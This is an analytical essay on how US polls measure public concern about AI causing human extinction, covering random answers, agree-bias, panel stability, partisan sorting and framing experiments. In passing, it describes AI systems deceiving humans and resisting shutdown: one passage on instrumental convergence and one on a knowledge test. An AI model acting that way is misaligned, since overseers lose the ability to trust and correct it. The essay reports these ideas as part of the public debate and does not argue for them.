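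In a 2018 survey on AI, 2,000 Americans could choose "I don't know". Between 10% and 13% chose it when asked whether AI or robots should be carefully managed, and about a quarter did when asked whether automation would create or destroy more jobs. Extinction is surely a harder subject than jobs, so a quarter is a reasonable working guess for the share of Americans who would have chosen "I don't know" if offered it on a question about extinction, at least before the alarm of 2026.

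### How far nonattitudes move a percentage

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people to choose between two options. Three hundred of them have no opinion and pick at random, and the other 700 split 60:40. The first option gets 420 votes from people who mean it and about 150 from people who don't, so the poll reports 57% to 43%. In general, if a share k picks at random and a share p of the rest prefers the first option, the poll will show

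(1 − k) × p + k / 2

In this case the nonattitudes have moved the result by only three points, about as much as sampling error might. But only 420 of the 1,000 people actually hold the majority view. A newspaper could accurately report that most people with an opinion preferred the first option, but not that most people did.

The same arithmetic applies to Quinnipiac's 73%. If a quarter of the respondents had no opinion and picked at random among the four levels of concern, half of them, or 12.5% of the sample, would have chosen "very" or "somewhat" concerned. That leaves 60.5% who were concerned before they were asked. If that quarter all chose "somewhat" concerned instead, because it seemed a safe answer about a threat to human survival, the figure falls to 48%, below a majority. We can't tell from the published percentages which assumption is closer to the truth.

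Random answers distort a poll most when few people hold the view it measures. If 10% of those with an opinion expected extinction within a decade, and 30% of the sample answered yes or no at random, the poll result would be 22%. Estimates of how many people hold an extreme belief therefore need much more checking than estimates of general unease.

### Turning the statement round

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with any statement, whatever it says. Survey researchers can measure it by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If respondents are reacting to the content, the share who agree that "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" should match the share of the other half who disagree with the statement that he did not.

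Political scientists ran this test on 53 questions about rumours, conspiracies and political facts in the United States and China. On all but one, the statement found more believers in its original form than when reversed. For example, 53% of Americans agreed that Trump had refused, in a 2016 debate, to say whether he would concede if he lost, but only 32% rejected the statement that he had not refused. If acquiescence pushes the two versions equally far in opposite directions, their average removes it:

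(53% + 32%) / 2 = 42.5%

A follow-up in August 2025 found that the size of the effect depends heavily on who answers. The average gap between the two versions was about 12 points on an online panel with many low-quality responses, but only 5 on a better panel. On the weaker panel, people who claimed to have a postgraduate degree were especially prone to agree. This pattern did not appear on the better panel, so the researchers attributed it to careless and fraudulent respondents.

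Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may have inflated the 59% agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Rethink Priorities randomised whether the list of answers began with agreement or disagreement, excluded people who failed attention checks, and found almost the same result, 58%, when it asked about support instead. But no respondent saw a reversed version of the statement, and acquiescence could inflate support as easily as agreement.

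Suppose the gap would have been 5 to 12 points if half the sample had seen a statement that reducing extinction risk should not be a global priority. Subtracting half of that gap from 59% gives a corrected figure of 53% to 56.5%, which is still a majority. But the correction is based on other topics, and acquiescence could be larger for a risk that many people were hearing about for the first time.

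Most of the headline polls of 2026 asked how concerned people were or how great they thought the risk was. These questions don't ask people to agree or disagree, but they still name the danger and ask people to rate it. A question that gave both sides would be closer to a reversed statement. For example, a poll could ask whether people think advanced AI could wipe out humanity or that humans will be able to prevent this.

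### When "fifty-fifty" means "I don't know"

People who have no idea of a probability often say 50 when asked for a percentage, even though the question gives them nothing to agree with and no vague words to interpret. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) investigated surveys in which suspiciously many people had put the chance of unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, at exactly 50%. The cluster disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with the options marked on it. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people had used "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea.

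Later experiments suggest some remedies. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly gave members of a Dutch national sample either an open question or a line running from 0% to 100%. The line produced fewer answers of 50%, 0% and 100%, especially among people who were worse with numbers. For data already collected, analysts can try the method in Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, which redistributes the excess 50% answers.

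A pollster can also ask people whether the number they gave was a real estimate. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012), Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, then asked whether their answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. This question would be useful in extinction polls, but even great confidence doesn't prove that someone has a settled belief. In *Measuring Misperceptions?* (2023), Graham found that people who reported 100% certainty in falsehoods about subjects such as climate change often gave a different answer later.

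When Rethink Priorities asked for the chance of extinction by 2100, the question with a median answer of 15%, the mean was 26% and 13% of people said exactly zero. The report of the results gives no figure for answers of exactly 50% or 100%, but the published numbers narrow the possibilities. Split the public at the median. If the lower half averages m₁ and the upper half m₂, then

(m₁ + m₂) / 2 = 26, so m₂ = 52 − m₁

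Nobody in the lower half gave an answer above 15%, and about a quarter of that half said zero, so the lower half's mean, m₁, lies between 0% and 11%. The upper half must therefore have averaged between 41% and 52%. That average could result from a large number of them saying "fifty-fifty", or from answers spread fairly evenly between 15% and 80%.

If 15% of all answers were fifties that meant "I don't know", leaving them out would lower the mean from 26% to about 22% and probably lower the median too. Zeros can also mislead, since some people presumably use them to dismiss the idea rather than to claim that extinction is impossible.

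Answers to a differently worded question also give reason to doubt that people had these numbers in mind before they were asked. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities used a verbal scale, and about 66% of Americans called extinction by AI "not at all likely". Less than two months later, half the public put the chance at 15% or more. The two questions covered different periods, and a longer period allows more risk, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole change. Rethink Priorities warned that people might not understand what their percentages implied, and that a different question could produce very different answers.

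### Whether the public has an opinion on extinction at all

When YouGov's first results appeared in 2023, one response was that the public had no opinions about AI extinction yet, so any measurement would depend entirely on framing. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* lends this some support. It reports experiments on the USA Patriot Act, a much-discussed law that most Americans knew little about. Simple changes to the wording, content and answer options greatly changed the opinions people reported, because they searched the question for clues.

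But answers about extinction follow patterns that framing alone can't explain. In Elsey and Moss's survey, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9% for the next 10 years to 22% for the next 50. People answering at random would have given the same answers to both questions on average. The 9% also limits how many people can have been guessing. The scale runs from "not at all" through "slightly" and "moderately" to something stronger, so at least half of its options are "moderately likely" or above. Someone guessing at random would pick one of these at least half the time, so no more than about 18% of the sample can have been guessing.

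Coherent answers are still weaker evidence of an existing opinion than they seem, because people also answered coherently about invented bills. Labour voters had a consistent reason to support the Agricultural Trade Bill, but they can't have had an opinion on it before the interview. Coherence shows that people draw on something real, such as their politics or their trust in technology, but not that they had ever thought about extinction. The answers also don't always fit together. Younger Americans are more worried than older ones about extinction by AI, yet Rethink Priorities estimated that those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject the statement that preventing it should be a global priority. They may have thought other dangers were more urgent, but a pollster who had asked only one of these questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

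Polls therefore measure more than framing, but in 2023 many people probably made up their answers on the spot from more general attitudes. This fits Zaller's account better than Converse's. By September 2026 many more Americans had heard the argument, through Coxon's post and the reaction in Congress, so the share with no opinion has probably fallen. But people can hear that some researchers fear extinction without deciding whether those researchers are right, and an unfiltered question can't distinguish them from people who have decided.

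A pollster could find out at little cost. In a sample of 2,000, a random half would first hear that many people haven't thought enough about AI and extinction to have a view, and would be asked whether they have. A separate random split would give half the sample each direction of a statement. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is at most

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.044

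or 4.4 points before weighting. A filter effect as large as the 22 points that Schuman and Presser found for the courts would be unmistakable, and an acquiescence effect of 5 points would just be visible. If the share of all adults who were concerned fell from 73% to 50% once people could easily say they had no view, a politician who wanted to speak for most Americans would have to use the lower number.

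## Checking whether opinions last

In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Three years later, 45% did. YouGov asked different people each time, so the similar figures can't show how many people had changed their minds.

Public opinion can be stable because each person keeps giving the same answer, or because the national percentage stays the same while individuals change their minds. Anyone who claims that people really hold an opinion needs evidence that individuals' answers are stable, which comes only from interviewing the same people again. A government drafting a law that will take two years to pass has more use for evidence that the national percentage is stable, because it wants a majority to still support the law when it passes.

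### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has tested the first kind of stability on general questions about AI. It surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, then surveyed 1,241 of them (93%) again between 16 June and 19 July. For four questions it published the test-retest correlation, which measures how closely people's first and second answers match, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

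| Question | Correlation | People | National result, spring and summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's expected impact on the US over the next ten years | 0.64 | 1,089 | 42% and 39% negative |
| New data centres in the respondent's area | 0.55 | 1,241 | 49% and 61% opposed |
| How often the respondent had used AI in the past month | 0.66 | 1,237 | 38% and 34% "many times" or "almost every day" |
| How much the respondent had heard about AI | 0.56 | 1,240 | 78% and 76% at least a moderate amount |

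If opinions about AI's impact followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that about 72% of people were on the same side of the middle in both interviews and 28% switched sides. If everyone had guessed, half would have switched.

The third row, on how often people used AI last month, is a useful benchmark because it concerns their own behaviour. Their answers should change only if their habits change or they misremember. People's ten-year expectations for the whole country were almost as stable, which is a respectable result for opinions on a new subject.

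Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months, the only large shift in the survey. A correlation can miss such a shift because it reflects only whether people keep their places relative to one another. If everybody had moved one step towards opposition, it would have been a perfect 1. Annenberg therefore also calculated how far each person's answer had moved. The average change in opposition was 12.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.0 to 16.1. Comparing the two full samples gave 11.8 points and a wider interval, from 6.9 to 16.6. Surveying the same people again makes a real change easier to detect because it largely removes chance differences between samples.

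The 0.64 correlation covers only 1,089 of the panel's 1,241 people, apparently because Annenberg left out anyone who answered "not sure" in either interview. Nobody gave that answer about data centres, and that correlation covers the whole panel. In each round, 8% or 9% were unsure about AI's impact, and 12% of the panel are missing from the calculation. About 9% would be missing if the same people had been unsure both times, and about 16% if being unsure in one interview had no bearing on being unsure in the other. So roughly half of the people who had no opinion in one interview seem to have given one in the other. The correlation leaves out these changes, which makes opinion look somewhat more stable than it was.

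None of the four questions mentions extinction, and answers about extinction are probably less stable. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens its extinction question, and 18% said they were not sure, twice the share in Annenberg's question about AI's impact. That is a little below the earlier working guess of a quarter, but it still suggests that many people have not made up their minds.

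### Two explanations of the same number

Converse, whose interviews from the 1950s introduced the idea of nonattitudes, proposed a stark model of answers like these. Some people hold an opinion that never changes, and everyone else picks at random each time. If the two groups have the same average answer and the same spread, the correlation equals the share of people with fixed opinions:

r₁₂ = share with fixed opinions = 0.64

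Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews. In this model, 64% of the 1,089 have a real opinion about AI's impact, and 36% are guessing. If the people who were ever unsure also had no real opinion, the share with one falls to about 56% of everyone Annenberg interviewed twice.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, reanalysed Converse's interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He assumed that everyone has an opinion but that a survey question measures it badly. Someone who expects AI to do moderate harm might choose "somewhat negative" one day and "equal" the next, because neither quite fits. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If it is the same in both interviews,

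r₁₂ = reliability × true stability

where true stability is the correlation that an error-free question would have found. With a reliability of 0.7, true stability is 0.64 / 0.7, or about 0.91. People's underlying opinions would hardly have changed in four months.

The reliability of 0.7 is an assumption, and the estimate of true stability depends heavily on it. A reliability of 0.8 gives a true stability of 0.80, and one of 0.9 gives 0.71. Even if the true stability is 0.91, the correlation would fall to about 0.76 after a year and 0.45 after three if opinions kept drifting at the same rate.

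The two models have very different implications for a politician reading a poll. Converse's implies that more than a third of the people counted in the published percentage had no real opinion, while Achen's implies that almost all of them had one but the pollster recorded it inaccurately. Achen found that education and interest in politics explained little of the error. This is some evidence for his model, because if the unstable answers had come from people who didn't follow politics, those people should have shown much more error. He attributed most of the error to vague questions.

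A low correlation wouldn't prove Converse right either. In the imaginary town used earlier to explain Zaller's theory, the residents were all alike, so their answers in two polls would have a correlation of 0. Yet each of them had a real and reasonable view, which was that the town was fairly good.

### What a third interview adds

Two interviews give one correlation, which can't separate error from change. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that a third interview can. Suppose that reliability is the same each time, and that how people change in the second period has nothing to do with how they changed in the first. Write s₁₂ and s₂₃ for true stability in the two periods. Then

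r₁₂ = reliability × s₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × s₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Measurement error reduces the agreement between answers from two interviews equally whether they are four months apart or eight, but real change accumulates. The extra drop in agreement over the longer gap therefore shows how much people have really changed.

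Suppose Annenberg interviewed its panel again and found a correlation of 0.64 between answers in the second and third interviews. If the correlation between the first and third were 0.585, reliability would be 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.585, or 0.70, and true stability would be 0.91, as in the example above. If it were also 0.64, reliability would be 0.64 and true stability would be 1. Converse found something close to this second pattern when he asked about leaving electric power and housing to private business: answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart.

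Three equal correlations still wouldn't show that Converse was right, because they would fit a public in which 64% never change their minds and 36% guess just as well as one in which nobody changes their mind but everyone answers a poor question with some error. Heise's formula gives the total error but not who makes it, so researchers would have to look at individual answers to find out. If a minority were guessing, most people would give the same answer each time and a few would jump from one end of the scale to the other. If everyone made small errors, many people would move by one step and very few would jump.

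Sampling error is another obstacle. With about 1,089 people and Annenberg's weighting, a correlation near 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.045, so one panel of this size might be too small to distinguish 0.585 from 0.64.

### National percentages since 2021

Polls that put the same question to new samples are the second kind of evidence, and they go back further. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. YouGov's extinction question is closer to the subject. The share who were very or somewhat concerned rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and by the following spring it had reached the 45% mentioned above. YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be negative. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)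 gives two earlier readings on AI's effect on day-to-day life to compare with the one from September.

| Question | Results over time |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (March–April 2026) |
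| YouGov: AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (March–April 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since 2023, and it was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Opinion changed more within some age groups. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% to 55% over that period, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. These changes roughly cancelled out in the total.

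Concern about extinction has been less steady. The fall from 46% to 37% is larger than sampling error would normally produce, since the margin of error on the difference is about five points. The rise to 43% only just exceeds its margin, and the further rise to 45% could easily be chance. From March to June 2025, concern about extinction rose by six points and the share expecting negative effects on society rose by seven. Neither changed much over the following nine months. With so few readings, the similar movement may be coincidence, but we would expect it if many people answer the extinction question from their general feeling about AI.

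In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%. On balance, most of the rise in pessimism came from people forming an opinion rather than abandoning a favourable one.

The most striking change appears when YouGov divides its respondents by ideology. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction by AI stood at 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A 19-point rise on one side and no movement on the other is hard to attribute to sampling. Liberals went from three points below conservatives to 17 points above them, a swing of 20 points. Even if each of the four groups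 had only 300 people, and weighting cost as much precision as in YouGov's spring survey, the margin of error on that swing would be

1.96 × √(4 × 1.65 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.145

or about 14.5 points.

### The warnings of September 2026

People may have become more worried because they learned more about AI, aligned their views with their political side's, or had just heard alarming news. These explanations lead to different predictions, and the events of early September offer one way to compare them.

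Jacob Coxon posted his resignation and his warning on X on Tuesday 8 September. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt. The next day, the news site Semafor published *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), which reported that he had accused the industry of failing to grasp the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence.

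Better-known researchers then supported him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei and others. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control is a broader outcome than extinction, but the headline mentions only extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

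The Pentagon had rejected the warning by 10 September, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone following the story therefore heard researchers raise the alarm, politicians, mostly Democrats, repeat it, and a department of a Republican administration dismiss it.

Several of the polls discussed so far ended before any of this happened. Quinnipiac polled from 19 to 23 March, YouGov's spring survey ended on 2 April, Pew's ended on 28 June and Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July. The Politico poll began on 13 September, five days after Coxon's announcement. CBS News published its results on 18 September, YouGov interviewed for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, and Quinnipiac released its second poll of the year on 30 September, which it introduced by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". YouGov's comparison of liberals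 and conservatives has no field dates, so it can't safely be placed before or after these events.

### Did the news move opinion?

Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life in the same words in March and September. If the warnings had made Americans more negative about AI in general, the share expecting more harm than good should have risen. Instead it fell from 55% to 53%, a change well within sampling error. But this is a weak test of concern about extinction, because someone could believe everything in Coxon's thread and still expect AI to be useful at work in the near future.

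Other evidence suggests that people's answers about risk did change in response to the warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers the poll for *The Economist*, reports rising concern in its title. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as the warnings, so the trend it describes may well have begun before them.

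Two Quinnipiac University polls can't show whether concern about extinction changed between March and September, because their questions differed. In March, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, which covered every worry from lost jobs to fake videos. In September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

The longer series give a better idea of how long such effects last. YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause. Concern had fallen nine points by March 2025, perhaps because the initial alarm wore off, but it had returned to 45% by the spring of 2026. That was months before Coxon resigned, so September's headlines can't have caused the recovery. Pew's series is evidence against a purely temporary reaction. The share who were more concerned than excited rose 14 points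 between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and similar systems became widely known, and it has not come back down in the three years since.

### Learning or taking sides

That lasting jump could plausibly reflect learning. People met a technology that most of them had barely heard of, formed a view and kept it. The changes since 2025 are harder to explain this way, because people's estimates of their own knowledge have hardly moved. In Quinnipiac's polls, 47% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025 and 45% said so in March 2026, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. People may still have learned without feeling better informed, and more of them had used AI.

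YouGov found that views on AI extinction risk changed a lot among liberals and not at all among conservatives. If everyone had learned the same lesson, conservatives' views should have changed too. Opposition to new local data centres, by contrast, rose by similar amounts in both parties. In the Annenberg panel, it went from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

Party differences on AI in general changed in the same direction before the warnings. prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a blog's copy of a Pew analysis, reports that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In YouGov's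 poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The questions differ, so the exact gaps aren't comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to have produced this sequence.

Political scientists call this partisan sorting, meaning that people's opinions come to line up with their political side. It could happen without anyone changing their mind about AI, if people who worry about it have become more likely to call themselves liberals. Separate samples can't rule this out, but a panel that followed the people who called themselves liberals in 2023 could.

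A test by the consultancy Engagious offers some evidence of how the same message could push liberals and conservatives apart. One of the arguments it tested for worrying about catastrophic AI risks cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Musk is not a left-wing figure. This fits Zaller's point that people resist messages that clash with their loyalties. Learning and sorting can therefore happen together, since everyone may hear the same warning but only one side may accept it.

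The case for political sorting has weaknesses. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI causing extinction, a four-point gap with a margin of error of about ten points. A few weeks earlier, YouGov had asked about "a technology" instead of AI and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. Either the divide on extinction mostly opened after April, or it runs between liberals and conservatives more than between the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) also found that the parties had not yet taken firm positions. In its survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. Though large, this 65-point gap was the smallest on any issue in the survey. AI regulation also had the largest share of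 people, 24%, who thought the two would have done about the same.

On balance, sorting explains the split between liberals and conservatives better than learning or news does, though news may have widened it in September. Converse found that people's party loyalties were far more stable than their opinions on policy, so a worry that becomes part of being a liberal will probably last after news coverage fades. But conservatives, 44% of whom still shared the worry in September 2026, may come to see it as one that belongs to the other side.

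## Checking what people know and how information moves them

An opinion can last for years and still rest on very little knowledge. Someone who has feared intelligent machines since seeing a film about killer robots at age ten has a stable opinion, but few of us would call it informed. A politician who says that public concern is informed needs to show what people know about AI, and ideally how learning more would affect their concern.

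### Three meanings of "informed"

Being informed can mean having heard about AI, using it, or knowing the arguments for and against extinction risk. In Annenberg's survey, most Americans had heard a fair amount about AI, but only about a third used it often.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 65.6% of survey respondents knew AI can give a wrong answer even when asked for a fact. Only 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", the usual term for making things up, but 53.3% said they had come across a hallucination themselves. Some people had evidently met the problem without hearing its name, so researchers who ask about technical terms may underestimate what people know.

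People can know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing why some researchers expect AI to kill everyone. One step in those researchers' argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because doing so makes it more likely to reach that goal. None of the polls discussed so far tested the public on ideas like this, and many specialists don't know them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and only 21% knew it fairly well or better.

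### A knowledge test and its flaws

In the autumn of 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes how the firm tested what people knew about current AI by listing abilities and asking when, if ever, AI would have them. The firm classed the 24% of people who got at least 12 answers right as having high knowledge, the 61% who got 8 to 11 right as moderate and the remaining 15% as low.

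It then described "superhuman AI", which outperforms the best humans at almost all mental tasks. People judged whether each of six benefits was a good reason to build it, and whether each of six risks was a good reason not to. The table gives three of each.

| Reason | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Risk: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
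| Risk: transformation of human society and values | 66% | 61% | 50% |
| Benefit: abundance and an end to scarcity | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| Benefit: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Benefit: ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |

High scorers gave more weight to the risks and to most of the benefits. This may be partly because people who know little about a subject are reluctant to call anything a good reason. But the gap between high and low scorers averaged about 8 points across the six benefits and 25 across the six risks, so this reluctance can't explain most of the difference on risk.

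The test itself may explain more of it. Two of the abilities it asked about were deceiving humans and acting to avoid shutdown, and Bryson Gillette marked people correct if they said AI already has them. Those answers are defensible, but anyone who believes them has an obvious reason to worry about more powerful systems, so the score partly measures beliefs about danger.

The risk question was also easy to misread. It asked whether potential extinction was a good or bad reason *not* to build a technology, and 23% of the whole sample called it a bad reason. Some of them presumably thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others may have meant that extinction would be bad. If low scorers misread the question more often, knowledge would appear to go with concern even if the two were unrelated. Age is a less likely explanation for the link, because almost half of the high scorers were 55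 or over and older people are usually less worried about extinction.

The same survey gives a different result if "informed" means using AI or feeling knowledgeable about it. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who worked in AI (52%) and people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert (46%). Daily users and low scorers came next, at 39% each. All these groups also supported some form of regulation, but depending on the definition, a campaigner on either side could truthfully say that informed people agree with them.

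### Two more correlations

*Study Report*, by Travis M., found no link between people's self-rated knowledge of AI and their concern about it. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes its own studies, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025, recruiting them through its own platform, Positly. They rated their knowledge of AI and their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes to superintelligence. The rank correlation between knowledge and average concern was −0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.1, so any consistent relationship must be weak.

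This is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's survey because the two measured different things. Clearer Thinking relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge. In Bryson Gillette's survey, such estimates were a poor guide to test scores, as 45% of high scorers and 42% of moderate scorers called their understanding basic. Clearer Thinking's measure of concern was also very broad, covering 16 issues, of which superintelligence ranked 13th.

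Field measured knowledge of AI safety more directly, by asking experts how well they knew four of its concepts. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (correlation −0.23), though that statement covers more than extinction. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

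Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The survey is weak evidence for this because only about 10% of the 1,090 people who received it responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to respond. The ERA Fellowship, a programme for AI safety researchers, funded the work and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents, and they rated the statement that risks are overstated about 1.7 points lower than everyone else did on a five-point scale.

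So small a group can create most of a correlation by itself. Suppose the safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, and that familiarity had no effect within either group. With standard deviations of about 1.3 for familiarity and 1.2 for agreement, the correlation would be

0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.18

The two-point gap and the 1.3 are guesses, but they show that the result may reflect little more than the fact that AI safety researchers know their field's terms and worry about its subject.

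### Why a correlation does not show what learning would do

People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about the dangers, so concern can lead to knowledge as easily as the reverse. A person's job can also produce both. Someone who joins an AI safety organisation will learn what instrumental convergence means and work with colleagues who take extinction seriously. Among engineers, knowledge could instead go with less concern, because people who expect AI to go well are probably more willing to build it.

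Even a strong correlation would only describe differences between people. To predict what would happen if the public learned more, we need to give information to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who didn't receive it.

Field and Clearer Thinking both tried this on a small scale. Field randomly assigned the experts one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. If their answers varied as much as those before the reading, a comparison of two groups' final answers would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, too wide to detect anything but a very large effect.

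Travis M. reports that half of the Clearer Thinking sample saw a one-sentence definition of each issue, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. The full description of superintelligence ended by raising the possible end of all life on earth. Average concern was 0.14 points higher with the longer texts, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the report concludes that the extra information made no difference. That goes too far. The median concern was 2.63 and three-quarters of people scored above 2, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.93 if the scores followed a bell curve. The margin of error on the difference is then

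1.96 × 0.93 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ 0.18

The true effect could therefore be anywhere from zero to a third of a step on the scale. Everyone in the experiment received some information, so it measured the effect of learning a little more.

### Headlines about extinction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran much larger experiments to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three studies between February and June 2024. All were in the United States except 1,500 in Britain.

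Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years or how serious they would be. The third study, with 4,800 participants, was the only one in which everyone answered all of these questions.

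The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Their ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. Ratings on a ten-point scale in the third study rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

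There was no consistent evidence that existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher. Immediate harms also remained the bigger worry, since people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing them than existential harms, and more likely to do so.

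People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, which is strange if they were imagining everyone dying. They may not have been, or the scale may have kept them from showing the difference, since anyone who rates widespread job losses nine out of ten can rate extinction only one point higher.

The experiments show that a few alarming headlines can modestly shift people's answers within minutes. We can't tell whether the effect lasted, because the researchers didn't question the same people again. Readers also learn from the headlines that experts are worried, but not much about why, so the shift could reflect trust in experts as much as understanding. And the results are about individuals, so a government or newspaper with limited time might still neglect one danger to focus on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*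 (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, makes this point about funding and regulatory attention.

### Messages that make people want to act

Campaigners usually want people to act on AI, and worry alone may not be enough. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested which messages would prompt action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

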